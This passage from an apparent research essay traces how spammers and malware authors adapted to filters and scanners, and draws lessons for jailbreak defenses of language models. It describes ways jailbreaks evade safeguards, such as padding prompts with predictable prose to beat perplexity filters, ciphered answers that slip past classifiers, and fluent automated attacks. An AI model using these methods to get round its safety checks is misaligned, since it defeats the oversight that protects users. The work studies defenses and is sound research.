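Disguising words can make spam easier to catch, because few people put digits in the middle of words. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, analyzed 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos collected between July 2003 and April 2004. About 80% used some trick to confuse filters, but the share without any tricks was growing. He thought some spammers had realized that tricks gave them away, and he expected the savvier ones to use fewer in 2005. This is the closest example in spam of the predicted shift toward fluent text, although these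 spammers were returning to the undisguised writing they had used before filters existed.

Data from Microsoft's Hotmail service show the opposite trend. According to conference notes published by Apache (2004), Geoff Hulten of Microsoft reported that the average spam message used 1.33 tricks in 2003 and 1.73 in 2004. Both trends could be real if some spammers stopped using tricks while others combined more of them. The samples also differed, since Sophos used decoy addresses and Hotmail asked volunteers to label their own mail.

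Spammers could also put the whole message in a picture, where a text filter couldn't read it. The security company Kaspersky considered graphics the distinguishing feature of spam in 2006. But *Is Email Business Dying?* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2014), which studied an archive of 5.5 million messages, found image attachments in less than 5% of spam in every year from 1998 to 2013. The difference may be partly because Kaspersky was describing spam on the Russian internet. Image spam may also have attracted disproportionate attention because it was so hard to filter.

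### Adding innocent words

A spammer can also leave the sales pitch unchanged and add words that are common in legitimate mail. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many added words it takes to get spam past a filter. They trained two filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages labeled by Hotmail users. Both filters give each word a weight, but the maximum entropy filter chooses its weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

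| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Educated guesses from public text collections | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| About 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

*Words needed to get half of the blocked spam past each filter, from Lowd and Meek. The top row gives the best result for each filter.*

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but a spammer who could send test messages could fool it more easily. It relied more heavily on a few words, so a spammer who found those words needed fewer of them. A filter's accuracy on existing spam was therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to attack.

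Adding random dictionary words backfired because so many spammers had already done it that an unusual word had become a sign of spam. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu found that the effect of adding common words depended on the filter. They made 1,000 versions of one short spam message, each with 100 common English words added. The SpamBayes filter accepted 943 of them as legitimate, and CRM114 accepted none.

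The only effective defense Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often. Before retraining, the strongest attack made the naive Bayes filter block 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter block over 99% less. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. However, the attacker in this test kept using the same word lists. Lowd and Meek did not test new lists against the retrained filters, and they assumed that a company could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

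Retraining can also harm ordinary users, because a filter that learns from spam full of innocent words may start to treat those words as suspicious. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an experiment in which this raised the false-positive rate. One proposed remedy was to ignore common words, which an attacker can easily guess.

A list of unrelated words is itself an artifact. In 2005, Lowd and Meek pointed out that a spammer could hide the list by finding or generating plausible paragraphs that contain the words, and they suggested using a language model to do this.

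### A filter that expects the spammer to adapt

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave an early mathematical model of this contest. The spammer gains 20 points for each message that gets through and loses one point for every word added or replaced. The spammer makes the fewest changes that get a message past the filter, as long as the gain outweighs the loss.

The filter can anticipate this. Let $A(x)$ be the message that the spammer would send in place of $x$. The probability of seeing a particular message $x'$ as spam is then

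$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

The filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam that the spammer would have turned into the exact message it is checking. An innocent-looking message can therefore count as spam if the spammer would have turned enough spam into it.

| Spammer's method | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects the method |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not reported |
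| Adding up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Replacing up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

*Number of spam messages missed, out of 481, from Dalvi and colleagues. These results are for the lowest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail.*

The improved filter fully offset the effect of added words. A spammer who makes only the minimum changes needed produces messages that barely pass, and the filter can look for such messages. Similarly, the perplexity of Boreiko and colleagues' adapted jailbreaks ended up just below the threshold. Replacing words with synonyms worked better than adding words in this test, and the improved filter still missed about a third of the spam that used synonyms.

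The model favors the filter, which is built with knowledge of the spammer's costs and method, while the spammer doesn't know that the filter has changed. Dalvi and colleagues therefore also let the two sides respond to each other repeatedly. When spammers could only add words, the contest never settled, but the spammers didn't become steadily stronger either. The filter's performance alternated between two levels. Once spammers used certain words, the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail, so spammers dropped them. The words then became signs of legitimate mail again, and spammers went back to using them.

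### Twelve years of spam and six filters

Several researchers have used SpamAssassin's rules to track which tricks spammers used over time. In 2006, Calton Pu and Steve Webb sorted the techniques into those that died out, those that persisted and those with a more complicated history. Two years later, Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends* repeated the study with 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007.

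| Pattern | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Died out | 48% | 51% |
| Persisted | 13% | 31% |
| Complex | 39% | 18% |

*Share of SpamAssassin rules showing each pattern, from Irwin and Friedman.*

The two studies agree that about half of the techniques died out, but this may be partly a coincidence. Pu and Webb did not publish their exact method for sorting the techniques, so Irwin and Friedman had to invent one. Their method counts a technique as extinct if it rarely appeared, and never counts one as persistent if it is missing from the final month. With an average of about 3,400 messages a month, a technique that appeared in one of every 5,000 messages would be missing from about half of the months by chance.

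In 2010, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues studied changes in the filter as well as in the spam, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*. They ran 2,223,353 spam messages from 1998 to 2010 through six releases of SpamAssassin from 2002 to 2009. They used only the rules that examine the message, because they could not reconstruct old lists of blocked senders. The messages came from decoy addresses, so the archive includes spam that a filter would have stopped.

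For every release except the newest, the new rules matched the most spam around the time of the release and less afterward. The 2007 release matched more rules than any other release on over 65% of the spam from 2006, but on less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

Guerra and colleagues also compared how common individual features were before and after SpamAssassin began to detect them.

| Feature | Before detection | After detection |
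|---|---|---|
| Fake Outlook message ID | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sender's computer has a name typical of a home connection | 1% | 7% |

*Share of spam with each feature, from Guerra and colleagues.*

Most features became rarer after detection, but these examples are among the largest changes in each direction. Of the ten persistent features that Guerra and colleagues list, five concern how the sending computer identifies itself. Spammers often sent mail through home computers infected with malware. They could easily stop writing in capitals, but they couldn't give up these computers without finding another way to send millions of messages. The increase may therefore reflect the growth of networks of infected computers rather than a response to SpamAssassin's rules.

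Spammers can also have good reason to keep a feature that a filter detects, because a single match rarely blocks a message. The message still gets through if its total score stays below the threshold, and it can still reach many recipients if they use other filters or none.

Old kinds of spam persisted alongside new ones. In 2010, the newest release was the best match for only 60% of messages, and older releases matched the rest better. Some spammers were probably still using old mailing software or believed in old methods.

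Guerra and colleagues also grouped the messages by which releases caught them. One group, 36% of the archive, mostly got past the releases from 2002 to 2005, but the 2007 and 2009 releases caught at least 99% of it. This group still made up almost half of all spam in 2010, three years after SpamAssassin began catching nearly all of it. Another 41% of the archive was what they call classical spam, such as undisguised advertisements for pills. Every release caught more than half of that group, yet it accounted for about 20% of spam in 2010. Many spammers evidently kept using methods that a popular filter could already detect.

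### Did the filters cause the decline?

Guerra and colleagues interpret the falling match rates as evidence that spammers noticed the new rules and changed their methods, but the rates could also have fallen without any reaction from spammers, because developers write rules for tricks that are already common. According to Guerra and colleagues, SpamAssassin's developers mainly dealt with kinds of spam that made up at least 10% of the total. If a trick's popularity drifts between 2% and 12% for unrelated reasons, and developers write a rule whenever it passes 10%, its popularity will usually be lower later on.

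Random drift is a less convincing explanation for a feature that falls from 23% to 1%. But spammers also replace their software. A fake message ID is probably a quirk of a particular mailing program, so it would disappear with the program, whether or not filters checked for it.

Spammers' use of HTML to disguise words, one of the main examples, rose in 2003 and began to decline slowly at the end of that year. Guerra and colleagues argue that detection caused the decline, but the SpamAssassin rules they examined first appeared in June 2004, after the decline had started. Spammers had to deal with many filters at once, and other filters may have detected the trick earlier, so SpamAssassin's release dates can't show whether detection caused the decline.

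The evidence from Hotmail is better because it covers two similar tricks, one easier to detect than the other. In 2003, about 5% of spam sent to Hotmail used HTML character codes for ordinary letters. Legitimate mail rarely does this, so the trick was easy to detect, and it had practically disappeared by 2004. Over the same period, the share of spam that split words with invisible HTML rose from 7% to 15%. Spammers could split a word in many ways, some of which were hard to detect. A general loss of interest in HTML tricks would not explain why one disappeared while the other roughly doubled. This is only one pair of tricks, but it fits the idea that spammers moved away from tricks that filters could detect and toward ones they could not.

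In 2004, by contrast, the independent researcher Terry Sullivan concluded that spam evolves slowly and that its volatility is a myth. He applied SpamAssassin's rules to about 2,500 messages and used a statistical method that reduces many measurements to a few main dimensions. Guerra and colleagues report that a dimension that stayed stable over time captured 70% of the information, while one that changed over time captured 16%.

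Sullivan's data and method both favor a finding of stability. The spam came from the personal collection of Juntunen (2004), who had saved everything he received since late 2000. Sullivan also used a single version of SpamAssassin, which detects a new trick only if it matches an existing rule. Still, the result shows that many familiar features of spam persisted while individual tricks appeared and disappeared.

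### More natural or only different?

The evidence that spam became more natural is mixed. Kaspersky reported that spammers in 2006 often disguised their messages as personal letters to get people to read them. The disguise could also help against filters, but spammers would have had a reason to use it without them. Wang and colleagues found that about 80% of spam in 2013 was in a simple text format, up from about half between 2003 and 2010. But messages in a simple format don't necessarily have natural wording, and they can still contain HTML.

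The evidence that spam changed is stronger. Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *A review of spam email detection*, trained filters on mail collected between 2000 and 2010, then tested them on other collections from as late as 2018. In the worst case, the filter was wrong 48.81% of the time. Some of this error comes from new products and topics and from differences between the collections, rather than from deliberate evasion.

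Spam that defeats an old filter may be no harder for a new one to catch. In tests at TREC, a US government-supported conference series, filters performed about equally well on old and new spam. But filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks older. These results suggest that spammers kept changing their methods without making much lasting progress, as in Dalvi and colleagues' model. Defenders, however, had to keep collecting new examples and retraining their filters to maintain the same performance.

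Spammers could also make up for blocked messages by sending more of them. Wang and colleagues report that spam grew from about 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 90%. Filters may have contributed, but sending email was so cheap that spam would probably have increased a lot anyway.

### Senders and money

Other defenses blocked email based on its sender rather than its wording, so more fluent writing would not have helped spammers get past them. Email providers share lists of internet addresses that have sent spam and refuse mail from those addresses. Spammers adapted by renting infected home computers, in at least one case for $3 a month each, and by sending as much as possible before the lists were updated.

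An internet provider can also spot infected customers without reading their mail. According to notes published by Apache, Richard Clayton did this at a British provider by looking for customers with many failed deliveries. Spammers' address lists contain many dead addresses, so a large number of failures is a strong warning sign. At first, the system found about 40 infected customers a day.

Authentication systems such as SenderID and DKIM let a receiving server check whether a message came from the domain it names. Spammers adopted SenderID early, since they could register a new domain and truthfully say that their mail came from it. Authentication mainly helps by making reputations more reliable, because spammers can't impersonate a trusted company as easily and a new domain has not yet built a good reputation.

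Economists and computer scientists also proposed charging for email, either in money or in computing time. The Apache notes include a calculation by a skeptic at the 2004 conference. If 30 of every million recipients buy something, a charge of 0.1 cents per message costs the spammer

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times \$0.001}{30} \approx \$33$$

per sale. That would make many products unprofitable. But at a response rate of 0.7%, a sender who earns $33 per sale could afford to pay 23 cents per message. A charge high enough to stop indiscriminate spam might therefore have little effect on well-targeted mail, and these proposals were hard to introduce because they required so many people to take part.

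Defenders can also target payments. A business that sells through spam has to receive payment however the messages are worded, so payment is close to a conserved feature. At the same conference, the law professor Lawrence Lessig proposed rewards for people who traced unlabeled spam to the business that profited from it. Audience members objected that tracing often required police powers, and that spammers' low margins would make the rewards small. Banks and card companies are better placed to act, because they can refuse to process a seller's payments without finding out who sent the messages.

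Language models remove much of the labor that once limited natural-sounding spam. A spammer can now cheaply produce a different, fluent message for every recipient, which weakens filters that look for misspellings, repeated text or lists of unrelated words. Personal messages may also get more replies, which would give spammers a reason to send them even if there were no filters. But better writing does not improve the sender's reputation, hide a burst of failed deliveries or provide a bank account, so defenses based on those features are weakened much less.

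## What did malware authors do when scanners learned their signs?

Malware authors changed how their programs looked each time scanners learned to recognize them, but the new versions often looked less natural than the old ones. The first big change was encryption, which hid the code that scanners searched for but filled the files with random-looking data. Some authors later tried to make that data look ordinary.

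### Viruses that changed their form

In *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, Nachenberg (1997), an antivirus researcher at Symantec, describes the early stages. The first file-infecting viruses put an identical copy of themselves into each new program, so a researcher could pick a sequence of bytes, called a signature, that appeared in every copy and was unique to that virus. Early scanners did little more than search files for known signatures.

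Virus writers responded by encrypting most of the virus, usually with a different key in each copy. A processor can't run encrypted code, so each copy carried a short, unencrypted routine that decrypted the rest. That routine stayed the same from copy to copy, so scanners searched for it instead. But a short sequence of bytes is more likely to turn up in a harmless program, so false alarms became more common.

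Polymorphic viruses then removed this last constant part. They carried an engine that wrote a new decryption routine for every copy, and some engines could produce billions of billions of billions of different routines. Antivirus companies had to write a separate detection program for each of the more complex viruses, which could take months.

Antivirus companies eventually found a better method: running the suspicious program inside a simulated computer. If the program contained a virus, the virus decrypted itself, and the scanner could then search the simulated memory for an ordinary signature. This worked because the polymorphic engine varied only the encryption and decryption routine, not the underlying code. A company could now add a new polymorphic virus to its scanner within minutes or hours. The main difficulty was deciding when to stop the simulation, since most files are harmless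 and users won't wait five minutes for each one.

The decryption routine's exact bytes were an artifact, and virus writers found a way to vary them. Decryption itself was much closer to a conserved feature, because an encrypted virus can't do anything until it decrypts itself.

Nachenberg attributes the growing complexity of viruses partly to antivirus companies. This supports the claim that attackers abandon a detected artifact, but not that the defense makes them more dangerous. A polymorphic copy does the same things as its parent, and the polymorphic engine is often far more complex than the virus it protects. The extra work went into getting past scanners. On a computer with no scanner, a simple virus would have done just as much damage.

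### Packed files and entropy

Encryption gave scanners a new artifact to look for, signs that a program had been packed. A packed program contains a compressed or encrypted copy of its real code and a small routine that restores the code in memory. Programmers first used packing to save disk space, and harmless software still uses it, so signs of packing don't prove that a program is malware. They do mean that the visible part of the file may show little about what the program does.

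Scanners looked for packing by measuring a file's entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of bytes in the file that have the value $i$. The entropy detector for prompts used the same formula, but applied it to a model's predictions for the next token. Here the result is 0 if every byte is the same and 8 if all 256 values are equally common. Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem*, give averages of about 4.7 for English text and 6.2 for ordinary machine code. Well-encrypted or compressed data comes close to 8, and several popular tools treat anything above 7 as packed.

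Some malware authors then lowered the entropy of their files. In 2012, researchers reported that samples of Zeus, malware that steals banking passwords, padded their encrypted data with repeated bytes. Padding makes a few byte values very common, which lowers the entropy but leaves the encrypted data just as unreadable. Kim and colleagues beat a perplexity filter in much the same way by adding predictable prose to the prompt.

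Specialists knew about such tricks but often dismissed them as rare, and nobody had measured how common they were. Mantovani and colleagues collected 50,000 malicious Windows programs from 2013 to 2019, all with an entropy below 7 in every section. They ran each one in a virtual machine for up to 40 minutes and watched for code that the program wrote into memory and then executed. They discarded the programs that did too little to judge, which left 46,295.

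| Type of program | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Packed, with low entropy | 14,583 | 31.5% |
| High-entropy data hidden where the entropy checks did not look | 5,386 | 11.6% |
| Neither | 26,326 | 56.9% |

*Malware chosen for its low entropy, from Mantovani and colleagues.*

The 31.5% is a share of low-entropy malware, not of all malware. If a fifth of all malware had low entropy, for example, low-entropy packing would account for about 6% of the total. In a separate set of 476 low-entropy programs from targeted campaigns by organized hacking groups, 15% were packed. Such groups are usually more skilled than ordinary criminals, so the technique doesn't seem to be a sign of an especially capable attacker.

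The figures also don't show how many authors were trying to evade entropy checks. About 12% of the low-entropy packed programs used methods that lower entropy, such as padding. About 86% scrambled bytes in simple ways that leave entropy unchanged or raise it slightly. An author who had never heard of entropy checks might choose these methods because they are easy to write. So the evidence that entropy checks changed malware is strongest for the 12%.

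An antivirus product may still catch a file that gets past an entropy check. The main collection included only files that at least 21 antivirus engines had already labeled as malicious. This requirement ensured that the files were malware, but it left out any that had fooled most engines.

Other ways of detecting packing without running the program did badly on these files. Two tools that look for the signatures of well-known packers flagged about 2% of the packed programs and about 10% to 13% of the unpacked ones. The best machine-learning classifier detected only 70% of the packed programs, according to Cisco Talos, the research group of a security vendor that employed one of the study's authors.

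Entropy checks also misled researchers. The largest earlier study of packing included only files with an entropy above 7, which excluded all low-entropy packing. Studies of jailbreaks can have the same problem when they select attacks by appearance.

### Imitating a normal program

A mimicry attack imitates normal activity closely enough that a detector doesn't flag it, which goes further than the packed files, which only had to avoid one suspicious number. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied such attacks on a detector called pH. It monitors a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. During training, pH learns which short sequences of calls are normal for the program, and it later slows the program down when unfamiliar sequences appear.

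Let $A$ be the set of all call sequences that the detector accepts, and $M$ the set of all sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack is possible if and only if

$$A \cap M \neq \varnothing$$

so that at least one sequence belongs to both sets. The same condition applies to a jailbreak filter, with $A$ as the prompts that pass and $M$ as the prompts that obtain the harmful answer. The difference is that nobody can list all the prompts in $M$. Wagner and Soto could describe both of their sets with simple rules, so a computer could search for an overlap in less than a second. A defender could run the same search before relying on a detector.

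They tried this with an existing attack on a file server, which pH detected in its original form. At first the search found no sequence that would avoid an alarm, because three of the calls the attack needed always raised one. They therefore changed the attack to create a hidden administrator account instead of giving the intruder an interactive session. The search then found a sequence that would raise no alarm, with well over 100 calls, of which only eight carried out the attack.

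Wagner and Soto's laboratory result was incomplete. They never built or ran the modified attack, and checked only that a similar, stricter detector accepted the sequence of calls. They tested one attack, one server program and one detector, and wrote that it was not clear how serious a threat mimicry would be in practice.

The original attack script is better evidence of what real attackers did. It automatically tried to escape from a "jail", a protection that confines a program to one part of the file system. Many other attack scripts contained the same code, and Wagner and Soto suspected that the author had copied it. A common but weak protection had therefore led attackers to include a way around it by default, and anyone who copied the code got the workaround too. Something similar could happen with jailbreaks if a popular template included a way past a common filter.

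### Blending into network traffic

Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006), in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, applied the same idea to network traffic. Toolkits already allowed novices to create polymorphic attacks, but these tools mostly made attacks look different from one another, not like normal traffic. A detector called PAYL took advantage of this. It learned how often each byte value appears in normal traffic and flagged packets with unusual frequencies. (A packet is one of the small units in which computers send data.)

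PAYL worked well against existing attack tools. The most advanced one available, CLET, was already designed to match the byte frequencies of normal traffic, but PAYL would have caught every one of its attacks even at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

In a blending attack, the attacker learns an approximate profile of normal traffic, then encodes and pads the malicious code until its statistics match that profile. Fogla and colleagues trained the detector PAYL on two weeks of web traffic to their department, more than four million packets. The attacker needed only 8 to 40 packets of a given size to learn a good enough profile. The attacker had to spread the code over several packets to evade PAYL, and over more packets when the detector was stricter.

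| False-positive rate | Byte frequencies, small packets | Byte frequencies, large packets | Byte pairs, small packets | Byte pairs, large packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| 1% | 12 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

*Packets the attacker needed to evade PAYL, using the better of two encoding methods, from Fogla and colleagues. Small packets had 418 bytes and large ones 1,460.*

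Even a detector that flagged a tenth of all normal packets did not stop the attack. A more detailed version of PAYL, which counted pairs of bytes, was hardly better. It gave higher scores to both the attacks and normal traffic, so the defender had to raise the threshold. Defenders of language models have the same problem when they make a perplexity filter stricter.

The experiment used a real exploit and real traffic, but it was a laboratory demonstration. It assumed that the attacker knew which detector the target used and already controlled a computer that communicated with the target. Fogla and colleagues also noted that other detectors might still catch the attack, because some look for executable code in the traffic and ignore byte frequencies. The malicious packets had normal statistics, but they had to contain a working routine to decode the rest of the attack.

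### Machine code that reads like English

In 2009, *English Shellcode*, by Mason, Small and colleagues, showed that even this routine could resemble ordinary text. Shellcode is machine code that an attacker injects into a running program. Computers store both text and instructions as bytes, so some strings of English letters are also valid instructions, but few useful programs happen to form readable text.

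The researchers used a simple language model, trained on about 15,000 Wikipedia articles and 27,000 books, to write text one word at a time. After each word, a second program ran the text to check whether it carried out the next step of the decoding routine. The search ranked candidates by how many steps they completed, broke ties by the probability of the English, and kept the top 20,000. AutoDAN, 14 years later, also wrote from left to right, but it added its fluency and effect scores together.

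The result resembles English without making much sense. One published sample begins, "There is a major center of economic activity, such as Star Trek". Mason and colleagues say that a reader could tell it from real prose, but they were more concerned about automated detectors, which have to check traffic quickly. When they read the English shellcode as machine instructions, its mix of instruction types was closer to that of Wikipedia articles than to that of ordinary shellcode.

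This disguise takes up a lot of space. The researchers needed 2,054 bytes of text for a program that does nothing except exit. Moore (2009), who created the attack toolkit Metasploit, wrote on its mailing list that the method wasn't practical at that size. An attack often has room for only a little code. A small program could find and run a larger one elsewhere in memory, but the small program would not be in English, which would defeat the purpose.

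English shellcode was a proof of concept, and Mason and colleagues report that most real attacks at the time still used fairly crude disguises. By then, mimicry attacks had been public for seven years and blending attacks for three. Attackers probably had little reason to adopt elaborate methods while crude ones worked.

### Intrusions that use ordinary tools

Security products also watch what programs do, such as which files they change and which computers they contact, so a program's appearance matters less. Some attackers respond by using as little malware as possible. Operating systems come with tools that administrators use every day to run commands, schedule tasks and control other computers. An intruder with a stolen password can use these tools to copy files or create accounts without leaving a malicious program for a scanner to find. Security specialists call this "living off the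 land", and unlike English shellcode, it is common in real intrusions.

Using tools already installed on a system may be the closest thing in computer security to a fluent attack, since the intruder's commands can be identical to an administrator's. But avoiding detection is only one possible reason for its popularity. It also saves intruders the work of writing new tools, so many would probably do it even if nobody scanned for malware.

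To detect such an intrusion, a defender needs to know more than which tool somebody ran. Wagner and Soto found that nearly all the detectors of their time ignored the details of a system call, so opening a harmless shared file looked the same as opening the password file. They recommended recording these details, but even then, the same command can be routine maintenance from one account and theft from another. Prompt injection detectors face the same difficulty.

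In *Whetstones*, a laboratory study of malware that adapts over several generations, Luo (2026) found that the kind of defense determined the direction in which the malware adapted. Defenses that stopped no variant gave none an advantage, so there was no selection. A single author built both the malware and the main detector, so this is weak evidence about real attackers. But the result agrees with the history of viruses, where signatures led virus writers to encrypt their code and entropy checks led some to hide the encryption. It also fits Nasr and colleagues' finding that defenses based on prompting, some of which stopped almost nothing, did not noticeably change which types of attack succeeded.

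### A program must run, but a prompt only has to persuade

Malware and jailbreaks are most alike when a detector measures only appearance. A packer that pads its data and a jailbreak search that discards high-perplexity suffixes both change the measured property just enough to pass, and the result does not have to look natural to a person.

The comparison between malware and jailbreaks is much weaker on what the attacker has to preserve. A processor follows exact instructions, and a single wrong byte can crash a program. Nachenberg points out that a virus changing itself at random would mostly produce copies that don't work, which is why polymorphic viruses need such complex engines. A request to a language model can be worded in a huge number of ways, and a clumsy wording may still work. Natural-looking text is therefore hard to produce for malware but, as PAIR showed, easy for a jailbreak.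 English shellcode remained a curiosity, but that is no reason to expect fluent jailbreaks to be rare.

Defenders can also rely on malware's need to run. However a virus disguises itself, it has to turn into working instructions before it can do harm, and a scanner can run it in a simulated computer and wait for those instructions to appear. This method is limited because some malware does little when it detects a test. Mantovani and colleagues discarded 3,705 programs that had done too little during the test, and attempts to avoid analysis are one possible reason for their inactivity.

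For a language model, the nearest equivalent is to check the answer, but this is less reliable. Malware must decrypt its instructions before a processor can run them, whereas a model can write its answer in a disguised form that the attacker decodes later.

Malware authors can often get a copy of the scanner and test their programs in private until one passes. Wagner and Soto ran their whole search offline. People who attack hosted chatbots usually lack this advantage, because they have to send each attempt to the company that runs the chatbot. But a jailbreaker can also practice in private if the model is open-weight and the filter is publicly available.

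## Which defenses avoid creating a stronger attacker?

A warning sign should remain useful if an attacker can remove it only by giving up the goal of the attack. An encrypted virus, for example, can change its bytes freely but must decrypt itself to do harm. Malicious PDF files allow a cleaner test, because a program can alter a file many times and check whether each version still attacks the computer that opens it.

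### Conserved features in PDF malware

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), Tong, Li and colleagues ran this test on several malware detectors. Two of them, SL2013 and its successor Hidost, classify a PDF by how the objects inside it connect. Both separated ordinary malicious files from harmless ones almost perfectly.

The attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious file. It runs each variant on an isolated test computer to confirm that it is still malicious, and keeps the variants that the detector rates as most harmless. SL2013 withstood the attack on only 16 of 100 malicious files, and Hidost on two.

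The usual remedy is to generate evasive examples, add them to the training data, retrain the detector and repeat. Creating real files takes a long time, so researchers often simulate the attacker by changing feature values directly. But the simulated attacker can make changes that would break a real file. Tong and colleagues therefore identified the conserved features, eight of about 6,000 in SL2013 and seven of about 1,000 in Hidost, and barred the simulated attacker from changing them. One conserved feature is the chain of objects that leads to the script carrying out the attack.

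| Attacks used in training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% |
| Simulated, any feature can change | 62% | 70% |
| Simulated, conserved features stay fixed | 87% | 100% |
| Real EvadeML attacks | 96% | 98% |

*Share of 100 malicious files on which EvadeML failed, from Tong and colleagues.*

Training on real EvadeML attacks worked about as well as fixing the conserved features, but it mostly taught the detectors to resist EvadeML. Against a different attack, MalGAN, most detectors trained this way stopped nothing, while those trained with conserved features fixed stopped every attempt. (MalGAN produced only lists of features, not working PDFs.)

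Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to choose the eight most useful features for SL2013, but only three of those features were conserved, and the resulting detector was easy to evade. Some of the best predictors reflected attackers' laziness, such as whether the file named an author, and an attacker can add a name in seconds.

Conserved features alone were not enough either. A version of SL2013 that used only those eight features stopped every EvadeML attack. But harmless PDFs can contain scripts too, and this version missed 11% of ordinary malicious files when set to flag 4% of harmless ones.

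Tong and colleagues then attacked a third detector, PDFRate, by writing some of the file's labels in an alternative encoding that PDF readers decode but the detector did not. The version that used only conserved features stopped none of these attacks, but the one that used all the features, trained with the conserved ones fixed, stopped 98%.

An attacker who can't remove a conserved feature may still be able to hide it from the detector. For example, a jailbreak can use a cipher so that the answer still contains the harmful information but the classifier can't detect it.

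### What a change costs the attacker

Most features fall between the author's name and the malicious script: attackers can change them, but at a cost. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, treat this as a game. The defender publishes a classifier $f$ that accepts an input (+1) or rejects it (−1). The other player, who starts with input $x$, then chooses the $y$ that maximizes

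$$f(y) - c(x,y)$$

where $c(x,y)$ is the cost of changing $x$ into $y$. Getting accepted instead of rejected is worth 2, so this player makes the change only if it costs less than 2.

Hardt and colleagues tried the model on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. They measured each feature in standard deviations (SD), which describe how much it typically varies. They assumed that adding one SD of words cost spammers 0.1, while removing one SD of web links cost 1, because they need links to bring in customers. The table applies these costs to some invented messages.

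| Filter | Change needed to pass | Cost | Best choice | Spammer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | Send as written | 1 |
| Rejects short messages | 3 SD more words | 0.3 | Add words | 0.7 |
| Rejects messages with many links | 1.5 SD fewer links | 1.5 | Remove links | −0.5 |
| Rejects messages with many links | 3 SD fewer links | 3 | Stay blocked | −1 |

The length filter fails almost completely. The link filter lets one kind of message through, but only after the spammer has removed much of what made that message profitable. Neither filter makes the spammer better off than having no filter would.

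If a defender ignores how people adapt to a classifier, the classifier can lose most of its advantage over guessing. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reproduced the experimental setup of Hardt and colleagues and found that accuracy fell from 81% to about 54% once people could adapt. Guessing would give 50%.

A defender who expects attackers to adapt can set a limit so strict that changing unwanted messages to meet it isn't worthwhile for the attackers. But legitimate users near the limit then have to change their messages too. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) finds that this burden can fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

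The model's weak point is its costs. Hardt and colleagues call their own cost values rather arbitrary, and *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) describes the cost assumption behind their main result as strong and somewhat unrealistic. Costs also change over time. Making an automated attack readable was difficult in August 2023, but AutoDAN and PAIR could both do it by October, so a defender who had relied on that difficulty would have had to revise the estimate.

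### What different defenses take from an attacker

| Defense | What the attacker loses | What a failed attempt reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Judging answers for harm | Detail or accuracy in the answer, or time spent inventing a disguise | That the system stopped the answer, and roughly where |
| Training against attacks generated during training | The styles of attack that appeared in training | A refusal |
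| Rapid response | A working method, soon after the company notices it | That an old prompt no longer works |
| Query limits and account bans | Accounts, money and time | Often little until the ban |
| Secrecy and randomization | Knowledge of what to evade | A refusal that is harder to interpret |
| Restricting what planted text can cause | The harmful action itself, if the rules forbid it | Often nothing, because the attacker can't see the agent |

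When the harm is in the information itself, judging the model's answers comes closest to using a conserved feature, meaning one the attack can't work without. Attackers can still disguise the answer, as they did against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, but this often makes it less accurate.

The main practical objection to this defense used to be the computing it required, but that objection is now much weaker. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two-stage version of Anthropic's safeguards needed 27.8% as much computing as the older system, which checked prompts and answers separately, and the final version needed 3.5%. The share of ordinary traffic refused also fell, from 0.073% with the older system to 0.05%.

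However, these classifiers cover only weapons of mass destruction and work best where a company can describe the forbidden content precisely. Attackers also lose less accuracy as models improve.

### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

Training a model on a fixed collection of attacks has a poor record. Nasr and colleagues attacked three such defenses and succeeded every time against two, Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against the third, MetaSecAlign, adaptive attacks raised the success rate from a reported 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues argue from experience with image recognition that only training with attacks optimized during training has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used.

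*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to jailbreaks by training four attacking models to rewrite harmful prompts while four guard models learned to catch them. An attacker received less reward for any trick the guards had learned to recognize, so training pushed it toward other tricks. This selection pressure is deliberate and lets the defender learn from each new attack before outsiders can use it.

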